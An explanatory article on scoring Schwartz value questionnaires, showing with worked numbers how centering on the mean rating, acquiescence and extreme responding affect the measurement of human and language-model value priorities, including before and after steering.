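# Centering, Acquiescence and Scale Use in Scoring Language Models' Answers to Value Questionnaires

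## How value questionnaires are answered and scored

A value questionnaire measures how much importance a respondent attaches to broad goals in life, such as safety, pleasure, success or the welfare of others. Social scientists have used these surveys for decades to compare people and countries. AI researchers now give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to describe the values the models' answers express and to check whether attempts to change those values worked. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known questionnaires, which ask respondents to rate many values, one at a time, on the same scale. The usual scoring then subtracts the respondent's average rating from each score, which psychologists call centering, so that only the respondent's priorities remain. This step can help or mislead, depending on why the average was high or low.

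Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide people's lives. His original theory has ten of them: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. Achievement and power are neighbors because one action, such as winning a promotion, can serve both. Power (control over people and resources) is opposite universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). The refined theory of 2012 divides the same circle into 19 narrower values. For instance, it splits universalism into concern for justice, care for nature and tolerance, and it adds humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*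 (Schwartz, 2021) treats the circle as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many values as they need.

### The questionnaires

The oldest of the instruments is the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), which in its current form lists 57 abstract terms, each with a short gloss, such as "social justice (correcting injustice, care for the weak)". Respondents rate each term as a guiding principle in their lives, on a nine-point scale from −1 ("opposed to my values") through 0 ("not at all important") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). They first read the list and pick their most and least important values to anchor the other ratings, so the SVS mixes ranking with rating. It is slow, taking 10 to 20 minutes, and people with little schooling find it hard.

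Schwartz wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) to get around that difficulty. It never mentions values. Each item describes a person, and the respondent answers the question "How much like you is this person?" Schwartz deliberately had respondents compare the portrait to themselves. He explained in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that people who compare themselves to a portrait may think of many traits of their own that the portrait lacks, and so overlook a likeness in values. The 40-item PVQ-40 measures the ten original values with portraits of one or two sentences. One self-direction item begins "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her" and goes on to mention her own original way of doing things. Respondents choose among six labeled answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all".

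For the European Social Survey (ESS), which has interviewed samples across Europe every two years since 2002, Schwartz cut the set to 21 items, three for universalism and two for each other value. A power item begins "It is important to him to be rich." The survey used this version, the Human Values Scale, for its first eleven rounds. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20-item revision that replaced it from Round 12 (2025–26). The response scale is the same, but each item is now a single statement about "this person", with no separate forms for men and women, as in "It is important to this person never to violate rules or regulations." Researchers can score the new version for either 10 or 19 values, but Sommer and colleagues warn against comparing its scores directly with those from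 the old one.

The longest portrait version is the PVQ-RR, with 57 one-sentence items, three for each of the 19 values. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* gives the example "It is important to her to care for nature." The six possible answers run from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"); four express some likeness and two deny it. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) explains that people tend to think it socially desirable to call values important, so the scale needs finer steps on that side. Survey answers do cluster on that side. In the 2012 round of the ESS, with 54,673 respondents in 29 countries, the item on equal treatment for everyone averaged 4.97 out of 6, according to GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the scale. Even the item on being rich averaged 3.10, close to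 "a little like me".

Shorter questionnaires tend to measure each value less reliably. Schwartz reports an average internal reliability (alpha, an index of how well the items for one value agree, with a maximum of 1) of .57 for the 21-item version, against .77 for the PVQ-RR when researchers score it for the same ten values. Neighboring values are also hard to tell apart in the 21-item version. In the German data, a statistical model that GESIS fitted to the 21 items put the correlation between achievement and power at .98, and that between conformity and tradition at .92. Estimates of how many values this version separates differ. Schwartz counts all ten as distinct in 79% of the 71 samples he examined, while Schwartz and Cieciuch, citing earlier work, say that it separates only seven. If a respondent's power and achievement scores rise together, the overlap between the items may therefore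 explain this as much as the respondent's values do.

Sources differ in which way they number the answers. On the ESS card, 1 means "very much like me" and 6 means "not like me at all", the reverse of the PVQ-RR. Among studies that used 21-item versions, *Value priorities and value conflicts in patients with mental disorders* uses 1 for the closest likeness and *Rethinking vegetarianism* uses it for the least. Schwartz prints 0 for the lowest PVQ answer in a table that compares his instruments. Anyone who reuses a data set, or writes the scale into a prompt for a model, has to check which way the scale runs.

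### Scoring one respondent

Suppose that an invented respondent, Marta, answers the 21-item ESS version. GESIS recommends flipping her answers first, so that high numbers mean high importance. Subtracting each answer from 7 does this. The average of the flipped ratings on the items for one value is her raw score for that value. The average over all 21 items is her mean rating, which Schwartz's manuals abbreviate as MRAT. Each centered score is then a simple difference:

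centered score = raw score − mean rating

| Value (item numbers) | Answers on the card | Flipped ratings | Raw score | Centered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence (12, 18) | 1, 1 | 6, 6 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Self-direction (1, 11) | 2, 1 | 5, 6 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| Universalism (3, 8, 19) | 1, 2, 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 5.0 | +1.0 |
| Hedonism (10, 21) | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Security (5, 14) | 2, 4 | 5, 3 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
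| Tradition (9, 20) | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Achievement (4, 13) | 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| Stimulation (6, 15) | 3, 5 | 4, 2 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Conformity (7, 16) | 5, 4 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Power (2, 17) | 5, 4 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

Marta's 21 flipped ratings add up to 84, so her mean rating is 4.0. The procedure averages the items, not the ten raw scores, which would give 3.95 because universalism has three items and the others two. Marta mildly endorsed tradition, calling one of the two traditional portraits "somewhat like me" and the other "a little like me". Her score for it is still −0.5 because she endorsed most other things more. Without the flip, every centered score would have kept its size and changed its sign, and power and conformity would have come out as her top priorities.

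Most published research takes this last step or an equivalent one. Borg and Bardi, who have examined the choice between centered and raw values, note that researchers typically center each person's ratings or remove the mean statistically. The R package that Corbelli (2024) describes in *Computing Personal Values Scores*, which is independent of Schwartz, centers SVS, PVQ-40 and 21-item scores on the mean rating by default. A researcher who runs a model's answers through it will therefore get centered scores unless they switch the correction off.

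### Schwartz's reason for centering, and its limits

Schwartz observes that some respondents rate most values as highly important, some stay in the middle of the scale, and others rate only a few values highly. Two people who differ in this way get different raw scores on security even when security has the same place among their values. He also argues that an action usually serves some values and works against others. His example is attending church, which may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence but work against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The balance between these two groups of values therefore predicts churchgoing, and a person who rates every value at 6 has no more reason to go than one who rates every value at 3. Schwartz concludes that a study should measure the relative importance of values.

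The argument needs both premises. The first is that a person's mean rating reflects how they use the scale, but researchers dispute how much of it does. The second, about what drives action, can hold even if someone sincerely rates every value highly. Corrected scores do relate to other variables as the theory predicts. In one sample of Israeli students, nationalists had higher corrected scores than liberals on security (an average of 4.63 against 3.72) and lower ones on universalism (3.45 against 4.33). Such results show that relative scores carry information about people, but the discarded average may carry information too.

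To make the correction, Schwartz says a researcher can either subtract each respondent's mean rating, as above, or leave the scores alone and enter the mean rating as a covariate, a variable whose influence the analysis removes. He prefers both methods to full standardization, which would also give every respondent the same spread of ratings. In his view, differences in spread are real because they reflect how sharply people distinguish among their values.

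His manuals recommend centered scores for some analyses and raw scores for others. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016) sets out the division for the 57-item version, and GESIS does so for the ESS version. Centered scores are for comparing the value priorities of individuals or groups, including countries, and for correlating values with other variables such as age or voting. Raw scores are for studying how values relate to one another, through factor analysis, multidimensional scaling or the internal reliability of the items, and for regressions that use several values as predictors. The stated reason for using raw scores is that these analyses correct for scale use by themselves. That reason is weaker for reliability than for regression, because two items on the same value will correlate if some respondents rate everything high.

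Centered scores are appropriate for comparing a model's value priorities before and after an intervention. If the question is whether the model now endorses security more strongly than it did, regardless of changes in its other values, the raw score is the right measure.

Some respondents give the same answer to so many items that their measured priorities mean little, and researchers remove them before scoring. An anonymous script for cleaning SVS data, labeled as following the 2009 draft of Schwartz's manual, excludes anyone who used the rating 7 more than 21 times, or any other single rating more than 35 times, out of 57. The script is only second-hand evidence of the manual's rules, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The stricter limit on 7 fits the SVS instructions that a person ordinarily has no more than two values of supreme importance. Researchers cannot apply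 these limits unchanged to the PVQ, because they were set for 57 items with nine possible answers, but the reason for having a limit still applies. If a respondent answers 5 to nearly every item, the centered scores are all close to zero, and a single 6 is enough to create a top priority.

### Response styles and reverse-keyed items

Psychologists use the term response style for a habit of answering that has little to do with an item's content. The most important one here is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of what they say. A respondent who agrees that people should always follow rules, and later agrees that rules exist to be broken, is probably acquiescing. Respondents to the PVQ don't rate their agreement with statements, so the counterpart there is to call every portrait "like me".

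Acquiescence is one form of directional response bias, a pull toward one end of the scale or one labeled option regardless of the item. The ESS card and the PVQ-RR number their options in opposite directions, so a respondent drawn to the number 1 will appear to consider every value important on the ESS card and none important on the PVQ-RR, even though the same bias produced both results.

Extreme responding is the tendency to use the ends of the scale. Two people may both rate benevolence above power, but one gives them 4 and 3 and the other 6 and 1. Centering leaves these gaps of one and five points unchanged. Schwartz would read the larger gap as a sharper distinction between the values, but a critic could read it as a preference for strong answers, and we cannot tell which is right from the ratings alone.

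Socially desirable responding means choosing the answers that make one look good. A man who very much wants to be rich may tick "not like me" for the portrait of someone who wants to be rich, because the truth sounds greedy. Schwartz cites evidence from Finland and Israel that the tendency to present oneself favorably is unrelated to the tendency to report that values are important. This seems to conflict slightly with the reason he and Cieciuch give for the lopsided PVQ scale, which is that valuing things is socially desirable. The two claims could both be true if nearly everyone feels some pressure to rate values as important, but those who care most about their image don't feel it more than others. Neither rules out pressure on particular items, such as the one about money.

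The standard way to control for acquiescence is to include reverse-keyed items, on which agreement lowers the score. A questionnaire on sociability might include both "I enjoy parties" and "I prefer to spend my evenings alone", and score the second in reverse. Someone who agrees with every item then scores in the middle of the scale rather than as an extrovert.

The Schwartz questionnaires contain no reverse-keyed items. Every SVS item names a value and asks how important it is, and every PVQ portrait describes someone who holds the value being measured. *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* (Sandy, Gosling and colleagues, 2016) states that the 10- and 20-item short forms of the PVQ-40 have no reverse scoring. Some items contain a negative, such as the one about never violating rules, but answering "like me" still raises the conformity score. Flipping the ESS scale is not reverse-keying,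 because the flip applies to all 21 items.

Because no item is reverse-scored, a respondent who says yes to everything gets high raw scores on all ten values. High ratings for values on opposite sides of the circle, such as obedience and independence, are at most a hint of acquiescence, since a person may sincerely care about both. Subtracting the respondent's mean rating is therefore the main protection these instruments have against acquiescence.

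### Putting the questions to a language model

To give a model such a questionnaire, a researcher writes the instructions, an item and the answer options into a prompt and asks for a number. Because a model's reply can vary between runs, the researcher may repeat each item and average the results. Another method skips the reply and computes an average rating from the probability that the model assigns to each of the six options. Some choices don't arise in a human survey. The researcher can present each item in a fresh conversation, so that the model answers without any record of its other ratings, but the SVS procedure of first picking the most and least important values requires the whole list at once. The PVQ asks how much a portrait resembles "you", and the researcher must decide whether "you" means the model as it comes or a person described in the prompt. An instruction to answer as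 a described person is called a persona prompt. The model's answers are then scored in the same way as Marta's.

Steering a model means changing the values it expresses. A researcher can do this with an instruction in the prompt, by further training, or by altering the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each word. The target value is the one the method is meant to raise or lower, and any movement in the other values is off-target change. To test a method, the researcher administers the questionnaire before and after steering and compares the scores. If the target is security and its raw score rises from 4.0 to 5.0 while the other nine values stay the same, security has risen relative to them. If all ten scores rise by a full point, which is rating inflation, the centered score for security does not change, so the steering appears to have worked if the researcher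 reports the raw score but not if the researcher reports the centered one.

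## What centering does to scores, worked through in numbers

A simple model of a rating has three parts. The respondent considers a value important to some true degree, adds a personal constant that is the same for every item (the shift), and makes a small random error:

rating = true importance + shift + noise

Acquiescence is one possible source of the shift. The mean rating is the average of this expression over all items, and subtracting it leaves:

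centered score = (true importance − average true importance) + (noise − average noise)

Centering removes the shift, as intended. But each score now shows importance only relative to the respondent's own average, so centering also removes any real difference in how much people care about values overall. Three invented respondents show the problem.

| Respondent | True importance of security | True average over all values | Shift | Raw security | Mean rating | Centered security |
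|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | +1 | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Carla | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | +1 |

Ben and Carla have the same values, but Ben's raw score is higher because he rates generously. Ana cares more than either of them, but her centered score is the same as theirs. No calculation on these ratings can tell Ana from Ben, because the ratings depend only on the sum of average importance and shift. Telling them apart requires other information, such as answers to reverse-keyed items.

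Psychologists knew of this loss long before Schwartz. In the 1931 manual for their questionnaire, Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon warned that an apathetic person's highest-ranked value may be weaker than the lowest-ranked value of someone who feels strongly about everything (quoted in Clemans, 1966, *An Analytical and Empirical Examination of Some Properties of Ipsative Measures*). They called the missing quantity "value energy". Abdi (2022), in *Ipsative Data*, gives the example of two people who rank three occupations in the same order, although one would love all three and the other would dread them. He traces the word ipsative to Raymond Cattell, who coined it in 1944 from the Latin for "self".

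Whether the loss matters depends partly on how values are defined. Rudnev (2020), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, points out that centering is tied to a definition of values that stresses their order. Centering removes a person's general level of concern, which is not part of their values if values are priorities by definition. But if a value is also a strength of commitment, centering discards some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

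Centering removes about a third of the variance in the 2012 European data. GESIS reports standard deviations between 0.79 and 1.22 for the ten raw scores and between 0.63 and 1.00 for the centered ones, and the sum of their squares is about a third smaller after centering. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, computed the first principal component of the ten scores in the same survey, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between respondents. It accounted for 34% of the variance and correlated at .994 with the mean rating, so removing one is almost the same as removing the other.

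### Two steering results with the same centered gain

Suppose a researcher steers one model toward power and another toward benevolence, and measures ten values that count equally toward the mean rating.

| | Target, raw | Each other value, raw | Mean rating | Target, centered | Each other value, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, before | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Power, after | 5 | 4 | 4.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
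| Benevolence, before | 6 | 5 | 5.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 |
| Benevolence, after | 6 | 4 | 4.2 | +1.8 | −0.2 |

Both targets gain 0.9 in centered score and every other value loses 0.1. The raw scores have little in common. Power rose by 2 points while the other nine values rose by 1. Benevolence stayed where it was, at the top of the scale, while the other nine fell by 1. The centered gain depends only on the difference between these movements:

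centered gain of the target = 0.9 × (raw change of the target − average raw change of the other nine)

With k equally weighted values the factor is (k − 1)/k, or about 0.95 for nineteen.

In the power experiment, reporting only the raw gain of 2 overstates how selective the steering was, since half of that gain came with a rise across all values. The centered gain corrects for this, but the centered scores alone show small declines in the other nine values, even though the model now rates all of them higher, including universalism, the value opposite power.

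The raw gain of 0 makes the benevolence experiment look like a failure and the centered gain makes it look like a success, because the model still rates benevolence 6 but now rates it 2 points above the rest instead of 1. The ratings fit two explanations, and only the first would satisfy someone who wanted a kinder model. The model may have come to value benevolence more while also rating everything a point lower, so that the two changes canceled out. Or it may have come to value the other nine values less and benevolence the same as before.

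The top of the scale can also make a value appear to lose priority when a model simply rates everything higher. If the benevolence model had shifted all its ratings up a point, the nine values at 5 would have moved to 6, but benevolence would have stayed at 6. All ten centered scores would then be zero, so benevolence's score would have dropped by 0.9 without any change in priorities. Centering removes a shift completely only if every rating has room to move. Benevolence often has little room even in human data. In the 2012 European survey, the item about loyalty to friends averaged 5.09 out of 6.

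A study can use both the raw and the centered score. The raw change equals the centered change plus the change in the mean rating, so readers can calculate the raw change if a study reports the other two, but not if it reports only one of them.

### What subtraction cannot change

Subtracting one number from all of a respondent's scores doesn't change their order or the gaps between them. If a model rates benevolence 1.5 points above power, the gap is still 1.5 points after centering. Centering also doesn't change the correlation between a model's ten value scores and, for instance, the average scores of Danish adults, because the correlation formula already subtracts each profile's mean. It does change the distance between the two profiles. If a model rates every value exactly one point higher than the Danes do, the profiles differ by one point on each value in raw scores and by zero points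 in centered scores.

Averages over many respondents, or over many runs of one model, also keep their ranking if every questionnaire is complete, because centering then lowers all ten averages by the same amount. If answers are missing, centering can change the ranking. For example, a model might have a mean rating of 5 in one run, where it rates security 5 and refuses the power items, and a mean rating of 3 in another, where it rates security 3 and power 3.5. Security then has the higher raw average, 4.0 against 3.5, but power has the higher centered average, +0.5 against 0.

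A study that only ranks a model's values by importance will therefore get the same ranking with either score, as long as the model answers every question. But centering can change a comparison between respondents or between conditions, and can even reverse the direction of a difference. Clemans gives an invented example in which one person scores 58 on an attribute and another scores 50. After he adjusts each person's four scores to sum to 100, the first person has 23.5 and the second 29.2, because the first scored even higher on two other attributes. A steering experiment compares conditions, so its result can reverse in the same way.

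### Correlations that come from the arithmetic

If all values have the same number of items, a respondent's centered scores sum to zero, because each is a distance from that respondent's average. One score can then rise only if others fall. This makes centered scores correlate negatively with one another, whatever people's values are.

The size of the effect follows from a standard rule: the variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the sum of all the covariances. Here the sum is always zero, so its variance is zero. If k centered scores each have variance v, and their average correlation is r, the rule gives

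k·v + k(k − 1)·r·v = 0, and therefore r = −1/(k − 1)

The average correlation between centered scores is −0.11 for ten values and −0.06 for nineteen. Clemans proved that if the raw scores have equal variances and all correlate to the same degree, including zero, every pair of centered scores correlates at exactly −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of values. Under these conditions, ten values with raw correlations of zero and ten with raw correlations of +0.50 would have identical correlations after centering.

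In real data, raw scores correlate positively. In the six samples that Borg and Bardi analyzed, the average correlation between two of the ten values ranged from .16 to .39. Centering makes that average negative, so a correlation of −0.11 between centered power and centered benevolence is no evidence that the two conflict. The baseline for centered scores is −0.11, and correlations support Schwartz's circle only if they are above that baseline for neighboring values and below it for opposite ones. The circle doesn't depend on centering. Borg and Bardi also found it in raw scores when they mapped the values by how strongly they correlate, although the centered scores fitted a perfect circle better in all six samples.

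Many of the negative correlations found in ipsative tests are of this kind. Clemans worked out what share of the correlations should be negative, given the number of scales and how much the raw correlations vary. Under his assumptions, that share is always at least half. He predicted that 11 of the 15 correlations among the six scales of a later edition of Allport and Vernon's questionnaire would be negative in the female sample, and 12 in the male sample. The actual numbers in the manual are 11 and 13.

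The covariances of the centered scores with any variable outside the questionnaire also sum to zero, so if some values correlate positively with it, others must correlate negatively. In Borg and Bardi's results for the survey question about having a sense of direction in life, all ten raw scores correlate positively with the answer, from .06 for tradition to .23 for self-direction. After centering, the correlations run from −.08 to .11 and add up to .01. Security changes from .07 to −.08. People who rate security higher therefore tend to have a slightly stronger sense of direction, and only those who rate it higher relative to their other values tend to have a weaker one. A researcher with only the centered figures might wrongly conclude that people who value security have less sense of direction.

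Centering also affects how to interpret off-target change in a steering study. If the target value's centered score rises by 0.9, the other nine must lose a total of 0.9, or 0.1 each on average. Researchers can learn about side effects from how this loss is distributed, but not from its average. If a model steered toward power loses 0.6 on universalism and almost nothing on each of the other values, the steering has affected the opposite value in particular.

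### Questionnaires with unequal numbers of items

The centered scores add up to exactly zero only if every value has the same number of items, as in the PVQ-RR scored for nineteen values. Otherwise, each score has to be multiplied by its number of items before adding. Marta's ten centered scores in the worked example above add up to −0.5, but the total is zero when universalism is counted three times and every other value twice.

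The number of items per value is more uneven in the PVQ-40. The scoring key in Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire* lists six items for universalism and four each for benevolence and tradition, so universalism contributes 15% of the mean rating and benevolence 10%. If steering raises universalism by one raw point and changes nothing else, the mean rating rises by 0.15 and the centered gain is 0.85. A one-point rise in benevolence alone gives a centered gain of 0.90. The difference is small, but it favors values with fewer items when researchers compare how easily different values can be steered.

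The built-in correlations also become uneven when values have different numbers of items. The 21-item version has three universalism items. If its ten raw scores are unrelated and equally variable, then after centering, universalism correlates at −0.16 with each of the other values, and the others correlate at −0.10 among themselves. The average is still about −0.11, but universalism would seem to conflict with the other values slightly more than they conflict with one another. Subtracting the average of the ten raw scores, instead of the average of all items, would weight the values equally, but this departs from Schwartz's procedure.

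### What centering costs in prediction

Because any one centered score can be calculated from the other nine, a regression that includes all ten has no unique solution. This is a stronger reason to use raw scores in such regressions than the one GESIS gives, which is that the analysis itself corrects for scale use. A researcher who wants centered predictors has to drop one. Clemans showed that the prediction is equally accurate whichever score is dropped, even the one that correlates best with the outcome. Factor analysis has a related problem. Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, used an artificial example to show that treating ipsative scores like ordinary ones produces misleading results.

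Clemans also proved that, when the raw scores have equal spread, centered scores can never fit an outcome better than the raw scores they come from. He illustrated this with 129 students at the University of Washington, using six aptitude and achievement tests to predict their grades. The multiple correlation, which measures how well the best combination of predictors fits the outcome, was .59 for the raw scores and .47 for the centered scores. The raw social studies test alone correlated .53 with grades, higher than the six centered scores combined.

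Centering loses nothing only when the regression weights of the raw scores sum to zero, because adding a constant to all of a person's scores then leaves the prediction unchanged. Schwartz's argument about churchgoing amounts to a claim that the positive weights of some values cancel the negative weights of others. The weights probably don't sum to zero for ability tests, where a student who is better at everything should get better grades. Whether they do for values is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one outcome to another.

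The proof compares two ways of scoring the same answers, so it doesn't show that rating scales are better than questionnaires that ask for comparisons directly. Clemans cites a study by Talbott that compared the Edwards Personal Preference Schedule, a forced-choice personality test, with rating scales written for the same traits. The forced-choice test predicted eight of ten outcomes better. Newer scoring methods for comparative answers, which use a statistical model of the choices to infer each trait, are designed to avoid the zero-sum constraint.

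### Extreme responding survives

Adding a constant is only one way in which people differ in their use of a scale. Extreme responding stretches the distances between ratings, which calls for a multiplier:

rating = shift + stretch × true importance + noise

Subtracting the mean rating removes the shift, but each rating's distance from the mean is still multiplied by the stretch. Abdi prints a small table of invented ratings that contains both a shift and a stretch.

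| Rater | Ratings of five objects | Mean | Centered ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 9, 10, 9, 8, 10 | 9.2 | −0.2, +0.8, −0.2, −1.2, +0.8 |
| S6 | 4, 5, 4, 3, 5 | 4.2 | −0.2, +0.8, −0.2, −1.2, +0.8 |
| S2 | 10, 15, 10, 5, 15 | 11.0 | −1, +4, −1, −6, +4 |

S6 rates everything 5 points lower than S1, so centering makes their ratings identical. S2 ranks the objects in the same order as S1 and S6, but its centered ratings are five times as large.

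Suppose a prompt only makes a model answer more emphatically. Benevolence moves from 5 to 6 and power from 3 to 2, while the mean rating stays at 4. The centered scores double, from +1 to +2 for benevolence and from −1 to −2 for power. The prompt would appear to have worked if it was meant to raise benevolence, and to have backfired if it was meant to raise power. Researchers can check whether all ten values moved away from the mean in proportion to their starting distance from it. If they did, a change in emphasis explains the result at least as well as a change in values.

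### Standardizing and partialling

Within-person standardization corrects for stretch by subtracting the respondent's mean from each score, then dividing by the standard deviation of that respondent's scores. An ordinary analysis of Abdi's table of ratings, which standardizes each object's ratings across raters, mainly separates the most generous rater from the stingiest. After Abdi standardizes within each rater instead, the main division is between two raters who prefer one set of objects and four who prefer the rest.

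Besides erasing differences in spread, standardization multiplies random error, as Schwartz points out. In an invented example, one respondent scores 2 on nine values and 6 on benevolence. Another scores 4 on nine values and 4.5 on benevolence, because of a single item rated one point higher. Standardized over the ten scores, benevolence is +3.0 for both, so a random half-point difference gets the same result as a four-point preference for benevolence over every other value.

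Standardization also works poorly for steering experiments. With ten values, the highest possible standardized score is +3.0. If steering raises benevolence from 4.5 to 6 while the other nine values stay at 4, benevolence's standardized score is +3.0 both before and after, so the score doesn't reflect the increase.

Clemans asked for a different kind of standardization, applied to each attribute across respondents before any centering, because he thought ipsative scores mean little unless the attributes start with equal spread. When he doubled the spread of one invented attribute and halved that of another, the ipsative scores for the halved one correlated at −.57 with its ipsative scores under equal spreads. His warning applies less to value questionnaires than to a battery of unrelated tests, because respondents rate all values on one labeled scale. But values on which people differ widely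 will still affect differences in the mean rating more than values on which nearly everyone agrees.

Partialling, Schwartz's other method, uses the mean rating as a covariate. Centering assumes that when a respondent's mean rating is one point higher, each of their raw scores should be one point higher too. Partialling estimates the increase for each value from the sample. If respondents with a mean rating one point higher score only 0.7 higher on benevolence, perhaps because many of them are already near the ceiling, partialling subtracts 0.7 for each point of mean rating. It doesn't adjust for the spread of each person's answers, but like centering it removes any real difference in overall concern. The zero-sum constraint also remains, because each respondent's partialled scores, weighted by their numbers of items, still sum to zero.

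In large surveys, the choice between centering and partialling makes little difference. Borg and Bardi correlated the ten values with eight other survey answers using both methods, and the two results never differed by more than .06. Tradition, for example, correlated with religiosity at .30 after centering and .31 after partialling, against .33 for raw scores. With language models, partialling is not always possible, because it needs a sample of respondents whose mean ratings differ. A researcher who tests one model once before steering and once after cannot use it. A researcher with several hundred persona prompts can, but the correction then depends on which personas they chose.

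### The flat respondent

A respondent who answers 5 to every item has ten centered scores of zero, and so does one who answers 2 to every item. The scores are the same whether the respondent cares about all ten values equally or picked one option and repeated it. They can't be standardized, because that would mean dividing zero by zero.

A model that answers 5 to every item gets a centered score of zero on every value. In the item averages that GESIS reports for 29 countries, power is about 0.8 below the average respondent's mean rating and benevolence is about 0.6 above it. Compared with these figures, the model appears to value power unusually highly and benevolence unusually little, even though it gave both the same rating.

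Flat runs, in which a model gives every item the same rating, also distort averages. If a model's answers are flat in five of ten runs, and in the other five it rates benevolence 2 points above its mean rating, its average centered score for benevolence is +1. A model with a steady, moderate preference that scores +1 in every run would have the same average, even though the first model's preference is stronger when it appears. A steering method that only stopped the flat answers would double the first model's score. Reporting the spread of ratings within each run, and counting flat runs separately instead of averaging in their zeros, would reveal the difference.

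## Human survey evidence on what the mean rating measures

Nobody can tell from the ratings alone whether a respondent cares a lot about everything or just rates generously. Psychologists have therefore compared people's mean ratings with other measures, such as life satisfaction and how readily people agree with unrelated statements. The results don't support always centering the ratings or never centering them.

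### Habit or conviction

Schwartz holds that a high mean rating reflects how a person habitually uses the scale. *Acquiescent and Socially Desirable Response Styles in Cross-Cultural Value Surveys* (He, Dominguez Espinosa and colleagues, 2014) summarizes his reasoning that people can prefer different values, but no one can have more values than anyone else. If that is right, a high average can only come from the way a person answers. In a 2006 passage that Borg and Bardi quote, Schwartz wrote that the strongest factor in value ratings represents scale use or acquiescence and is "not a substantive common factor".

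Borg and Bardi think that the average rating also reflects conviction, which they call value-guidedness. On their account, someone who rates every value low may not care much about values as guides in life, while someone who rates at least some of them highly may be more guided by values in general. They point out that the answer options are labeled, and they expect most respondents to understand what the researcher wants to know. In their view, centering usually means that the researcher believes respondents cannot or do not handle the task properly. They accept that habit explains part of the average, but not all of it.

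Rudnev found four interpretations of the mean rating in the literature: a nuisance that must be removed before ratings can count as preferences, a response style, social desirability, and an overall level of motivation. No study had shown that any one of them was the sole cause, and several can apply to the same person. For example, a respondent who rates nearly every portrait at 5 may be highly motivated overall, quick to agree and keen to make a good impression.

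If the mean rating reflects only a response habit, it should correlate with a person's answers to other rating questions, whatever their topic, and predict little about the person's life. If it reflects value-guidedness, it should correlate most strongly with things that depend on having principles to live by.

### Borg and Bardi's six samples

Borg and Bardi analyzed six samples that differed in country, age and questionnaire. The British residents in the table are part of the European sample, so only five of the six are independent.

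| Sample | Questionnaire | Correlation of mean rating with first component | Misfit to a circle, raw | Misfit to a circle, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 327 psychology students, Britain | SVS | .995 | .195 | .155 |
| 69 students, Britain | PVQ-40 | .978 | .165 | .106 |
| 2,261 residents, Britain | 21 items | .994 | .082 | .070 |
| 151 adults, United States | PVQ-40 | .978 | .076 | .059 |
| 75 students, Iran | PVQ-40 | .992 | .229 | .153 |
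| 54,673 adults, 29 European countries | 21 items | .994 | .101 | .045 |

The mean rating closely matches the first principal component in every sample, including both students in Iran and the general population of Europe. The component accounts for 27% to 46% of the variance. These results don't show where the common pattern comes from, because anything that moves all of a person's ratings together would produce it.

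The misfit columns show how badly a map of the ten values fits the correlations between them when the values have to lie on a perfect circle (lower is better). Centered scores fit the circle better, which supports centering for anyone who already accepts Schwartz's theory. But Borg and Bardi had also expected centered scores to fit better in general, because removing irrelevant variation should make a map more accurate. When they let the map take any shape, centered scores fitted worse in all six samples. The difference was tiny in the European data (.038 for raw scores, .039 for centered ones) and larger among the psychology students (.078 and .128). The better fit to a circle is therefore weaker evidence for the habit interpretation than it first appears.

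Borg and Bardi also used unfolding, which places people and values on the same map and puts each person closest to the values they rate highest. Earlier work had produced two-dimensional maps from centered ratings, but with raw ratings Borg and Bardi needed a third dimension. The ten values still lay almost entirely in one plane, in the expected circle. People with higher mean ratings were closer to that plane, with correlations between mean rating and distance of −.76 to −.87. Researchers can therefore keep the mean rating in the analysis without losing the circle, if they give it its own dimension.

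### A sense of direction in life

Borg and Bardi tested what the mean rating measures by comparing it and the value scores with answers to other questions in the 2012 European survey. Self-direction correlated at .23 with the question about a sense of direction in life before centering and at .11 after, a drop from about 5% of the variance explained to about 1%. The mean rating alone correlated with the same question at .22, nearly as strongly as the best single value.

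| Survey question | Correlation with the mean rating |
|---|---|
| Feels positive about oneself | .24 |
| Has a sense of direction in life | .22 |
| Is always optimistic about the future | .21 |
| Had a lot of energy in the past week | .17 |
| Is in good health | .14 |
| Is religious | .11 |
| Often meets friends, relatives or colleagues | .09 |
| Often attends religious services | .07 |

Borg and Bardi had predicted this pattern. They expected value-guidedness to matter for well-being, because a sense of meaning probably depends on firm ideas about what is important, and to matter less for particular attitudes and habits. Centering changed the correlations with attitudes and habits little. For example, hedonism correlated with meeting friends at .21 in raw scores and .20 in centered ones. For all eight questions, raw scores produced the highest correlation with any value, although partialled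 scores matched it for attending services.

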